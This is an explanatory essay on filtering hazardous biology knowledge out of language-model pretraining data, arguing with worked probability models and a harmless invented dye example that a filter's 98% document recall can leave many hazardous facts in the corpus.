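# Redundant Hazardous Facts in Training Data and the Limits of Document Recall

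## What does it mean to say that a filter caught 98% of hazardous documents?

Pretraining data filtering means removing unwanted text from the material that a large language model learns from, before training starts. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by running it over an enormous collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this training as the first stage in making a modern AI system, and often the one that takes the most computation and data. Much of the text comes from the web, and researchers have found abusive and even illegal material in widely used corpora. The model gets its knowledge of chemistry from this text, along with any knowledge that would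 help someone make a weapon.

Developers can also deal with such knowledge after training, by teaching the model to refuse certain questions or by applying "unlearning" methods meant to erase the knowledge from the weights. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered the pretraining data instead because unlearning methods tend to leave some harmful content behind or damage other abilities. The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and nobody can recall them. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

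Most leading labs now do some filtering of this kind, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists it among five current safeguards. But the model cards that developers publish with a release often omit even the amount of data filtered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says this omission makes results difficult to compare.

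O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) are an exception. In *Deep Ignorance*, they published their filter's rules, test scores and running cost, and noted that no frontier developer had given a precise account of its own. They could publish this much because they filtered for proxy knowledge, which is biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to what a maker of biological weapons would need. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that led the work, explains in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance* that the motive for filtering is that a model that does not know how to make a bomb will be of little help to a bomber, even after someone has removed its refusals.

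### How the filter decides on a document

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used a version of DCLM, a collection of English web text, from which another company had removed duplicates. It held 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Nobody can read that much, so a program has to decide whether to keep each document, and the kind that needs the least computation is a keyword blocklist.

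To build their list, the researchers started with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as containing proxy knowledge. They prompted a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms unlikely to appear in general text from each paper, then to confirm that each term, on its own, related to biological risk. Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A random sample of these looks like ordinary laboratory vocabulary and includes "firefly luciferase", "memory B cells" and even "bioinformatics".

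The rule for applying the list is short. If a document contains two or more of the terms, the filter flags it. If it contains one or none, it stays in the corpus and nothing looks at it again. The program compares strings of letters and has no access to what the document says about the terms, so a virology protocol and a virologist's obituary can meet the same fate. A long document also has more chances to reach two terms than a short one. (When Chen and colleagues tried a keyword method, they scored the density of listed names in a document, which makes length matter less.)

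Researchers build a classifier by training a small language model on many labelled documents to output the probability that a new document is hazardous. They then choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. Chen and colleagues ran a classifier like this over their entire corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used one as an optional second stage, applied only to documents the blocklist had flagged. Their classifier was a version of ModernBERT-Large trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in chunks, and the whole document is removed if any chunk scores above the threshold.

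The threshold matters a lot. The researchers mostly set it at 0.0105, so the filter removed a document if even one chunk had a little over a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous. When they raised it to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

Without the second stage, the blocklist alone determines which documents are removed. The researchers filtered the pretraining corpus for their main experiments this way, which removed 8.42% of the documents, or roughly 34.5 million. They added the classifier for one version of a later, smaller training stage, where they wanted to keep more of the useful science. Because the classifier is applied only to documents that the blocklist flags, it can restore some of them but can't catch hazardous documents that the blocklist missed, however good the classifier is.

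### Recall and precision

Two ratios describe how well a filter sorts documents, both calculated from the same small table. Suppose someone reviews all 1,000 documents in a corpus and labels 100 as hazardous. A filter then removes 168 documents.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless | 70 | 830 | 900 |

Document recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed, here 98 out of 100, or 98%. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, here 98 out of 168, or about 58%. Missing a hazardous document (a false negative) lowers recall, and removing a harmless one (a false positive) lowers precision.

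Neither number means much alone, since a filter that deletes the entire corpus has a recall of 100%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats it as unavoidable that developers will either leave some dangerous text in or throw some useful text out. O'Brien and colleagues chose to throw useful text out. Even with the classifier in place, their filter removed a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Someone worried about dangerous knowledge would accept these losses and pay more attention to recall.

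### Where the 98% comes from

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98.02% on one test set and 98.21% on another. O'Brien and colleagues took these figures to suggest that the filter was probably removing the vast majority of proxy documents. How well the figures support that conclusion depends on what the test sets contained.

The hazardous documents in the smaller set were about 2,440 scientific papers and about 7,340 rewrites of them. The papers were of the same kind as those used to build the blocklist, but not the same ones. A language model had rewritten them as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. The researchers added the rewrites because the same knowledge can appear on the web in many other forms, which a test made only of papers would miss. But they told the model to keep all the technical terminology in the articles and lectures, and a blocklist works by matching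 such terms. These lectures are therefore much easier to catch than a lecture by someone who avoids jargon.

The larger set added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, about 1,030 as hazardous and 6,640 as harmless. The blocklist's recall rose slightly, from 98.02% to 98.21%, but only because the researchers had drawn the added pages from those it had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. It missed about 194 hazardous documents in both sets, out of some 9,780 in the smaller and 10,810 in the larger. The added harmless pages counted as false positives, which lowered precision from 58.28% to 44.02%.

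The 98% is the filter's recall on scientific papers and close paraphrases of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the 410 million documents of the actual corpus because they judged the labelling too large a task. They inferred that recall must be high enough because the filtered models scored poorly on questions about the subject, but this evidence is indirect.

A classifier can score well on a test and still perform poorly on a real corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared their classifiers on synthetic ones. The best reached an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.96. But when they added it as a second check on their real pretraining data, the resulting filter no longer reduced the harmful knowledge they were testing for. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

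Even if the filter's recall were 98% across the whole corpus, it would leave 20,000 of every million hazardous documents in the data.

### Documents, facts and what the model knows

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches. But a document is hazardous only because of what a model could learn from it, and the model can usually learn the same thing from other documents.

In an invented, harmless example, a dye called ostrel holds fast in wool only if the dyer adds vinegar to the bath. This is one fact, meaning a single claim that someone could put as a question and answer in a few words. A procedure, meaning a fixed series of steps towards some result, can be counted in the same way. Four documents in the corpus state the fact about ostrel. A paper in a journal of textile chemistry reports the experiment that established it. A textbook on natural dyes states it in one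 sentence in a chapter on fixatives. A newspaper story about a wool festival quotes a dyer who mentions it in passing, and a forum post advises someone whose scarf bled in the wash to try vinegar next time.

All four are carrier documents of the fact, meaning documents from which it can be learned, whatever they are mainly about. A carrier need not look hazardous, since unwanted text often sits inside otherwise benign documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites this finding from earlier work on data cleaning as an argument for removing passages and keeping the rest of the document.

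Suppose dyeing is a forbidden subject, and a developer filters out any document that contains two or more terms from a blocklist that includes "mordant" and "chromophore". The paper contains dozens of these terms and the textbook chapter has several, so the filter removes both. The newspaper story uses "mordant" once and the forum post uses none of the terms, so both stay. Each is a surviving copy, meaning a carrier document of the fact that remains in the corpus after filtering. The filter has removed half of the fact's carriers, but anyone who reads the remaining documents can still learn about the vinegar.

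If the newspaper story and the forum post are the two hazardous documents that the filter missed, the table above stays the same and document recall is still 98%. Recall would be even higher if the labellers had not marked the forum post about a ruined scarf as hazardous, because a document without the label cannot count as a miss. The table doesn't show how the facts are spread over the hundred hazardous documents. If each document states one fact that appears nowhere else, the filter has removed 98 facts out of 100. If all hundred repeat the fact about ostrel and contain no other hazardous facts, the filter has the same recall but has removed no facts, because the two missed documents still state that fact.

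Counting the surviving copies of a fact shows only whether a model had the opportunity to learn it, so researchers have to question the model to find out what it learned. As *DETER* (2026) points out in its discussion of classifier errors, a missed document stays available for ordinary pretraining, so the model trains on the forum post as it would on any other page. The model may still be unable to answer a question about ostrel, because one or two mentions among hundreds of millions of documents may be too few for it to learn the answer. A model can also learn more than any one document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which language models acquired knowledge by combining scattered hints in their training data.

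Recall measures the share of hazardous documents a filter removed, but people who fear misuse want to know about the model trained on what remains. If the filter removed every document containing a fact, the model has no statement of that fact to learn from. If some copies survive, the model may still learn it if there are enough of them. How well document recall predicts the share of facts removed depends first on how many documents usually contain each fact.

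## In how many documents does a single fact appear?

The number varies enormously. The answer to a popular quiz question can appear in tens of thousands of documents in a training corpus, while many of the facts in an encyclopedia appear in only a few sentences. This affects filtering because a filter that missed 2% of documents at random would leave about 200 copies of a fact that appears in 10,000 documents, and usually none of a fact that appears in three.

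Checking every document for every fact would take too long, so researchers choose facts that link a subject to an object, such as Dante to his birthplace, Florence, and count how often the two appear in the same document or sentence. This co-occurrence is only a rough sign that the text states the fact.

### Counting documents that name both things

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied the method to whole training corpora. A plain search for the city of Florence also finds people called Florence, so they used an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to and gives it a fixed identifier. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced an index of the documents that mention each entity. They then ran the linker over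 two sets of questions, including the quiz questions in TriviaQA. For each question, they took the entity in the answer, paired it with the entity in the question that most often appeared alongside it, and counted the documents that mention both.

TriviaQA questions typically had between 100 and 100,000 such documents in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mainly English text. If hazardous facts were this common, a filter with 98% recall would completely remove very few of them. But quiz questions are a biased sample, because people who write quizzes want someone to know the answers. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. This mattered little for their study of how a model's accuracy rises with the count, but it means their figures can't show how many facts a corpus lacks.

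### The long tail

Two later studies included facts with no matches. Both used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts that each relate two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) searched English Wikipedia for sentences containing both entities of each fact. They ignored capitalization and accepted alternative names, so "Boeing" counted as a match for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". The median fact was in a band that started at eight matching sentences. Their accuracy figures for common and rare facts imply that only about 3% of the facts had 1,024 or more matches.

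In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues counted the same facts in Wikipedia and in a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Their paper, *Under the Influence* (2026), used the counts in a test of influence functions, which estimate which training examples affected a model's output.

| Sentences naming both entities | Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) | Common Corpus sample (5.6 billion tokens) |
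|---|---|---|
| None | 1,875 facts (24%) | 5,938 facts (77%) |
| 1 to 9 | about 2,630 (34%) | about 1,190 (15%) |
| 10 or more | 3,221 (42%) | 601 (8%) |

For 76.8% of the facts, the two entities never appeared in the same sentence in the Common Corpus sample. Even in Wikipedia, this was true of 24.3%. These are ordinary facts, such as capitals and birthplaces, so the result is good evidence that not every fact appears many times in every large body of text.

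Counting sentences can also make a fact look more widespread than it is. A biography might name a painter and her home town in six sentences, but a filter either keeps or removes the whole biography. A fact with eight matching sentences in Wikipedia may appear in only one or two documents.

Entities are distributed in a similar way. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) annotates English Wikipedia with 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. About 4.3 million of these entities have at least one hyperlink pointing to them. Of those, roughly three quarters have ten links or fewer, and only 0.3% (about 13,000) have more than a thousand. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so an entity's link count is a fair estimate of the number of articles that mention it. These counts also limit how many articles can contain a fact about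 two entities, since the two can't appear together in more articles than the rarer one appears in.

Even among well-known things, a few are mentioned far more often than most. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions of countries in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, follow a Zipfian distribution. In the textbook version of this distribution, the second most common item appears half as often as the first and the tenth appears a tenth as often.

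When a few facts account for most of the hazardous documents in a corpus, document recall mostly measures how well a filter catches documents about those few facts. Suppose a corpus contains 100 hazardous facts, and each hazardous document states one of them. Three of the facts appear in 2,000 documents each, and the other 97 appear in five each. Of the 6,485 hazardous documents, 6,000, or 93%, repeat the same three facts. A filter that caught all of those 6,000 and missed every document about the other 97 facts would still have a recall of 93%.

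### Why the counts are too high and too low

A document can mention both entities in a fact without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one matching document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, such as the name of the Chrysler Building's architect when the question also depended on the building's height. The remaining 40% contained nothing helpful. At that rate, about 300 of 900 matching documents would contain the fact.

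Counting by sentence reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. A sentence about a minister flying home to Poland from a conference in Warsaw, Indiana, would count as a statement that Warsaw is Poland's capital, and so would a sentence saying that Warsaw's football clubs are the richest in Poland. Christoph and colleagues accepted such errors because they mainly needed to know which facts were more common than others.

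The counts can also be too low, because writers don't always repeat full names. Gottesman and colleagues found Wikipedia articles that referred to Buffalo, New York, as "the Queen City", "this city" and "his hometown". A search for the official name misses these mentions. Adding alternative names to the search brings in wrong results, because "Buffalo" is also an animal and a football team. As the researchers retrieved more passages, the share of correct results fell as low as 27% when they used alternative names and ignored capital letters, and to 84% when they used the official name alone. Their own index, which combines hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what words like "he" or "the team" refer to, stayed above 97%. It found more correct passages than a text search did for between 66% and 80% of the entities they tested, depending on the search method they compared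 it with.

A sentence count also misses facts that are split across sentences. In the forum thread about the invented dye ostrel, the person asking for help might name the dye and the person replying might name the vinegar. Anyone can learn the fact from the thread, but no sentence contains both words. Other facts aren't in sentences at all. *AFCS* (2026) describes a program that extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. Only 34.9% came from prose, and the rest came from tables, infoboxes, lists and numeric attributes. Wikipedia therefore probably contains some of the BEAR facts that scored zero, but in another form.

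Overcounting and undercounting probably don't cancel out. Famous entities appear together for many reasons, so overcounting should be worst for facts that are already common. Undercounting matters most for rare facts, where missing one page can turn a count of one into zero. This is the more dangerous mistake for someone checking a filter, because they would conclude that the fact was gone when a copy was still in the corpus.

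### How much depends on the corpus

The gap between 76.8% and 24.3% comes from what the corpora contain rather than their size. Wikipedia is the smaller corpus, but it has more than five times as many BEAR facts with ten or more matches. It is full of the kind of fact that BEAR tests, while the largest component of the Common Corpus sample is patent claims. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed repeated sentences from the Common Corpus sample, which lowers its counts somewhat.

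Even within Common Corpus, more text yields more well-supported facts. In a random sample of 1.3 billion tokens, 309 facts had ten or more matches. In the full 5.6 billion tokens, roughly four times as much text, 601 facts did, nearly twice as many.

A simple model can estimate how often a fact would appear in a much larger corpus. If text of a certain kind states a fact λ times per billion tokens on average, N billion tokens of it should contain about λN statements of the fact. If the statements occur independently, the chance that there are none is e^(−λN). A fact that appears once in every 10 billion tokens (λ = 0.1) therefore has a chance of e^(−0.56), or about 57%, of being missing from a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens. The 500-billion-token corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would contain about 50 statements of the same fact, if the mix of text were the same. Real statements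 cluster in particular websites and subjects, so more facts will be missing than the formula predicts. Even so, the share of BEAR facts with no matching sentence would probably be far below 76.8% in a corpus of that size.

Adding more text of the same general kind adds copies of facts but doesn't much change which facts are common. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their document counts in three collections, the Pile, C4 and the English part of ROOTS. The rank correlations were 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. A fact that is rare in one web corpus is therefore likely to be relatively rare in another, but a bigger corpus will contain more copies of it. If a filter misses the same share of documents in both, more facts will survive in the bigger one.

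Outsiders can't do these counts for most commercial models because the developers don't disclose the training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on little-known facts, uses counts from a public corpus as a proxy and warns that a particular model's training data may differ.

### Specialist and hazardous knowledge

The facts in these studies are general knowledge, but a hazard filter targets more technical facts. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) notes that earlier work on fact frequency focused on general questions and left rare biomedical knowledge largely unexplored.

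*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) comes closer, with counts of clinical abbreviations and their meanings in three public corpora. It counts the documents that contain both an abbreviation and its expansion, then multiplies that count by the fraction of a sample in which the abbreviation really has that meaning. If 1,000 documents contained both "PT" and "physical therapy", and 40% of the sample used "PT" in that sense, the estimate would be 400. The same correction would improve the counts of BEAR and TriviaQA facts. But the meaning of an abbreviation is vocabulary, and it is hard to say how far the results apply to laboratory technique.

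None of these studies counted hazardous facts in biology, chemistry or computer security. The number of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged isn't enough to work out how many documents contain each fact, because those documents could repeat a few thousand facts many times or contain millions of facts that each appear once or twice.

Textbooks, lecture notes and review articles repeat a field's standard methods, so those methods probably appear in many documents. The exact conditions that make a difficult step work may appear only in one paper and a few others that cite it. If misuse depends mostly on such conditions, filtering is more likely to work than the quiz questions suggest. The published counts cover everyday facts, so they can't settle whether this is the case.

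### Procedures

A procedure is harder to count than a fact, because it has no single subject and object to search for, and its steps may be in different documents. Suppose dyeing wool with ostrel takes four steps: washing the wool, adding vinegar to the bath, keeping the bath just below boiling for an hour, and leaving it to cool overnight. Thousands of pages about wool explain the washing, but only three mention that an ostrel bath has to cool overnight.

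At most three pages can contain the whole procedure, because only three include the cooling step. Removing those three would be enough in this example. But suppose that 40 pages mention the cooling and only three of them give the full recipe. Someone who counted only complete recipes would again conclude that the procedure was rare and that removing three pages was enough, but a model could still learn the cooling step from the other 37 pages and the remaining steps from elsewhere.

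Anyone reconstructing the procedure needs at least one surviving copy of each step and must know which steps belong together and in what order. Removing every document containing one essential step would stop them, unless they could guess the step or find it by trial and error. A useful count would therefore treat each step as a separate fact and also count documents that give the whole procedure. Kandpal and colleagues studied only questions with short factual answers and left open whether other kinds of knowledge depend on document counts in the same way.

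## How many facts survive a filter with a given document recall?

In the simplest model, a fact's chance of surviving depends only on the filter's recall and the number of documents that state the fact. With 98% recall, a fact that appears in one document has a 2% chance of surviving, and a fact that appears in 100 has an 87% chance. These percentages illustrate how repetition makes a fact more likely to survive, but they are not estimates of how many hazardous facts a real filter leaves behind.

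### Multiplying the chances

Let r be the chance that the filter removes any given carrier of a fact, and assume that its success with one carrier has no bearing on its success with the next. If r is 0.98 and the fact has two carriers, the filter removes both with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. In the other 3.96% of cases, at least one copy gets through. If the fact has n carriers, the filter has to succeed n times in a row, which it does with probability r^n. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore

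1 − r^n

and the expected number of surviving copies is n(1 − r). For a fact with 100 carriers and a recall of 98%, that is two copies on average. The actual number varies: 13% of such facts lose every copy, 27% keep exactly one and 32% keep three or more.

Engineers use the same formula for machines with backup parts. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* describes a "parallel" system as one that works as long as at least one component works. Engineers multiply the chances that each component has failed to get the chance that the whole system has failed. The carriers of a fact back one another up in the same way, but here the developer wants the system to fail.

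The table gives the chance that at least one copy survives.

| Carriers of the fact (n) | r = 90% | r = 98% | r = 99% | r = 99.9% | r = 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 63% | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 39% |

At 98% recall, a fact is more likely than not to survive if it has at least 35 carriers. The median BEAR fact would have eight carriers if each matching Wikipedia sentence came from a different article, which would give it a 15% chance of surviving.

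The 63% figure appears twice because a fact's chance of survival depends almost entirely on the expected number of surviving copies, which is one in both cases. If a developer moves to a corpus with ten times as many copies of each fact, the filter's miss rate must fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the same share of facts out.

A developer can also calculate the recall r needed to let at most a share s of facts survive. Solving 1 − r^n = s for r gives r = (1 − s)^(1/n). For s = 5% and n = 100 carriers, r is 0.95^0.01, or about 99.95%. Such a filter misses about five of every 10,000 hazardous documents, while a filter with 98% recall misses 200. For facts with 1,000 carriers, the same target requires a recall of 99.995%.

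Developers can raise recall by lowering a classifier's threshold, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that even low-quality classifiers can work well this way, given enough computation for training. But it is hard to confirm that a filter has reached 99.95% recall. O'Brien and colleagues' larger test set contained 10,809 hazardous documents, and a filter with that recall would miss about five of them. One or two more misses by chance would noticeably change the estimate.

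### If one copy isn't enough

So far, a fact has counted as surviving if at least one copy remains. A model may need several copies of a fact to learn it, so a calculation with a higher minimum is also useful. NIST's handbook also covers this case, as a system that works only while at least a given number of its components work.

Suppose a model needs five copies of a fact to learn it. At 98% recall, a fact with 100 carriers has a 5% chance that at least five survive the filter, compared with an 87% chance that at least one does. For a fact with 1,000 carriers, 20 survive on average, and almost always at least five. Needing five copies instead of one therefore makes the filter much more effective against moderately common facts but hardly helps with the most common ones.

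Nobody knows how thorough filtering must be for a large modern model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that models that learn efficiently might pick up knowledge from just a few mislabelled examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether larger and more efficient learners need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor, even on the same corpus.

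### A few very common facts

How many facts survive also depends on how unevenly the copies are spread among them. Suppose a hypothetical corpus has 1,000 hazardous facts, and each hazardous document states exactly one. If 900 rare facts appear in five documents each and 100 common facts appear in 1,000 documents each, there are 104,500 hazardous documents. A filter with 98% recall leaves copies of essentially all 100 common facts. Each rare fact survives with probability 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, so about 86 of the 900 survive. In total, about 186 facts, or 19%, survive.

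Facts in this corpus have 104.5 carriers on average. Putting that average into the formula gives a survival rate of 88%, which is too high because survival levels off as n grows. A fact that goes from 1,000 carriers to 2,000 was already almost certain to survive, so its chances barely change, but it raises the average as much as adding 200 carriers to each of five rare facts would. Whenever facts differ in how often they appear, a calculation based on the average overstates how many survive.

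So fewer facts survive the filter when the documents are spread unevenly than when the same number is shared equally among the facts. However, document recall then mostly reflects the common facts, which account for 96% of the hazardous documents here. Suppose a second filter catches 99.5% of the documents about common facts but only 65% of those about rare ones. Its overall recall is still 98%, but a rare fact now survives with probability 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, and about 895 of the 1,000 facts keep at least one copy.

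The limits are even wider without assumptions about probability. At 98% recall, the filter misses 2,090 documents. If it misses every document about two common facts and another 90 about a third, only three facts survive. If the misses are spread as widely as possible, all 1,000 facts survive.

People who sort documents by topic have long faced this problem. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* distinguishes between pooling a classifier's decisions across all topics into one score and averaging the separate scores for each topic. Large topics dominate the pooled score. On a collection of Reuters news stories, one type of classifier had a pooled F1 score of 89% but an average F1 score of 60% across 90 topics.

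Document recall is a pooled score that combines results across facts instead of topics. Calculating recall separately for each fact and averaging the results would give the second filter a score of 68%. That average would at least indicate a problem, but it still wouldn't give the share of facts removed, because a fact that has lost 98 of its 100 carriers counts as 98% even though two carriers remain.

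### When misses come together

The formula 1 − r^n assumes that the filter's errors are independent. They probably aren't, because documents that state the same fact often share vocabulary or style, and a filter that misses one may miss others for the same reason. In the extreme case, the filter catches either all of the documents that state a fact or none. The fact then survives with probability 1 − r (2% at 98% recall), however many documents state it.

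Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams each write a version and combining the outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that versions chosen at random fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder, the versions tend to fail on the same ones, even if the teams never communicated.

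The same argument applies here, with facts in place of inputs and carriers in place of programs. Misses on the same fact are independent only if all facts are equally easy to catch. Suppose pages about one dye are full of blocklisted terms and pages about another are written in plain English. A miss is then evidence that the page is about the second dye, and the filter will probably miss other pages about that dye too.

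Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed a standard statistical tool, the beta-binomial distribution, for failures of this kind. Applied to a filter, it gives each fact its own removal chance, p, which varies from fact to fact according to a beta distribution. Once p is fixed, the filter treats each of that fact's carriers independently. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the beta distribution. R Documentation's *Beta-binomial Distribution Family Function*, a manual page for statistical software, relates them to two more intuitive quantities:

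- r = α/(α + β), the average removal chance. If p has nothing to do with how many carriers a fact has, this is the filter's document recall.
- ρ = 1/(1 + α + β), the correlation between carriers of the same fact. It is close to 0 if misses are almost independent and close to 1 if the filter nearly always catches or misses a fact's carriers together.

The manual gives the example of animal litters, where siblings have more similar risks of malformation than animals from different litters. Here, a fact corresponds to a litter, and the documents that carry it correspond to the siblings.

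The chance that the filter removes all n carriers is a product of n fractions:

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

For r = 0.98 and ρ = 0.1, α is 8.82 and β is 0.18. The filter catches the first carrier of a fact with probability 8.82/9, or 98%. If it catches that one, the probability for the second rises slightly to 9.82/10, or 98.2%. If it catches the first 99, the probability for the hundredth is 107.82/108, or 99.8%. The product of all 100 fractions is about 0.63, so a fact with 100 carriers survives with probability 37%, compared with 87% if the catches were independent. Missing a carrier has a much bigger effect than catching one, raising the chance that the filter misses another given carrier from 2% to 11.8%.

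The next table shows the chance that at least one copy survives at 98% recall. Its first and last rows are the two extremes.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 carriers | 100 carriers | 1,000 carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 37% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Correlation reduces the number of facts that survive, but the filter still misses just as many documents, leaving an average of two copies per 100 carriers. Those copies are concentrated in fewer facts. A surviving fact has 2.3 copies left on average under independence and 5.4 with a correlation of 0.1.

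A developer can't tell whether correlated misses help or hurt without knowing how many copies of a fact the model needs. A correlation of 0.1 cuts the number of facts with any surviving copy by more than half, but it raises the chance that five or more of a fact's 100 carriers survive from 5% under independence to 14%.

The value of 0.1 is only an example. O'Brien and colleagues' test set could provide a rough estimate for their blocklist, since it contains more than 2,400 scientific papers, each with about three rewrites, but their published recall figures pool all the documents. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation could capture how software versions fail together, because the risk of failure varies so much between inputs. The risk that a filter misses a document may well vary as much between hazardous facts.

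### Procedures with several steps

The same calculation applies to documents that each give a complete procedure as to documents that each give a single fact. If 100 documents each contain the whole recipe for dyeing wool with ostrel, and a filter with 98% recall misses each one independently, there is an 87% probability that at least one survives.

The calculation changes if each step appears only in its own separate set of documents. Reconstructing the procedure requires a surviving copy of every step, so the chance of recovering it is the product of the chances for each step. NIST calls a machine that stops as soon as one part fails a "series" system. A scattered procedure is a series system in which each step has parallel copies, so a step is lost only if all its copies are removed.

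Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each contained in 100 documents. Each step survives with probability 0.867, so all ten survive with probability 0.867^10, or about 24%. The filter therefore removes at least one step about three times in four, even though any particular step usually survives. If some steps are more common than others, the rarest matters most. With nine steps in 1,000 documents each and the tenth in only three, the chance that all ten survive is 6%, almost exactly the chance that the tenth step survives.

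These results are even more sensitive to correlation than the results for single facts. For the ten steps with 100 carriers each and a correlation of 0.1 within each step, all ten survive about once in 20,000 cases if every step has its own independent removal chance. They all survive 20% of the time if one removal chance applies to the whole procedure, perhaps because people write about all of its steps in the same plain language. The second assumption seems more realistic for steps from the same craft.

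Even if a copy of every step survives the filter, a model may not be able to put them together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts in separate documents, such as who a character's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models learned the individual facts, but when asked for the birthplace of a character's spouse, they did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. They usually got it right if they could reason step by step. Current models routinely reason this way, so scattering the steps over different documents is weak protection by itself. However, linking two facts is much easier than putting ten steps in the right order.

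A model might also fill in a step that has no surviving copy. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across their training data. In one experiment, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. But where it works, counting surviving copies will underestimate what the model can learn.

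### The least safe assumptions

Like independence, the assumption that each document states only one fact is doubtful. If the filter misses a textbook chapter that states 50 facts, all 50 survive. Grouping facts in this way doesn't change the expected share that survive, as long as the filter's chance of catching each document stays the same, but it makes the actual share vary more by chance. Two filters with the same recall could leave very different numbers of facts behind because one happened to miss a few long textbooks.

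The assumption that a filter is equally likely to catch every carrier of a given fact is the one most likely to make the filter look better than it is. Published recall figures leave out carriers that nobody labelled as hazardous, such as the forum post about ostrel, and a filter may be very unlikely to remove those.

If removal chances differ between carriers, the chance of removing them all is the product of those chances, not r^n, and a single carrier with a low removal chance can largely determine the result. A fact with five carriers has a 9.6% chance of surviving if the filter has a 98% chance of removing each. If one of the five is a passing mention that the filter has only a 20% chance of removing, the fact's chance of surviving rises to 1 − 0.98^4 × 0.2, or 82%. For a fact with 100 carriers, one such mention raises the chance of survival from 87% to 97%.

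## Which copies of a fact does a filter tend to miss?

A filter tends to miss copies that don't resemble the documents its developers had in mind. Such a copy might be one sentence on a page about something else, an explanation in everyday words, or a page in another language. If most facts have a copy like this, missing one or two copies per fact is enough to leave most of the facts in the corpus. If only a few facts do, the filter will mostly miss copies of those facts and may remove the others entirely.

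### Genre

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers. They thought papers were plausibly the main source of the knowledge they wanted to remove, but a classifier trained on papers might not recognize the same knowledge in other kinds of documents. They therefore included the rewrites of each hazardous paper (a lecture transcript, an exam and an article) in both the training data and the test sets. They kept each paper and its rewrites together when dividing the documents, so the test sets never included a rewrite of a paper from the training data.

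The blocklist missed roughly 194 documents in the smaller test set. Even if all of them were rewrites, it caught 97.4% of the rewrites, and even if all of them were exams, it caught about 92% of the exams. So changing a text's format isn't enough to get it past the blocklist, at least when a model does the rewriting and keeps the technical terms. Those terms can be missing from transcripts of real lectures, because speakers say "this stuff" while pointing at a slide and transcription software can turn an unfamiliar term into ordinary words that sound similar.

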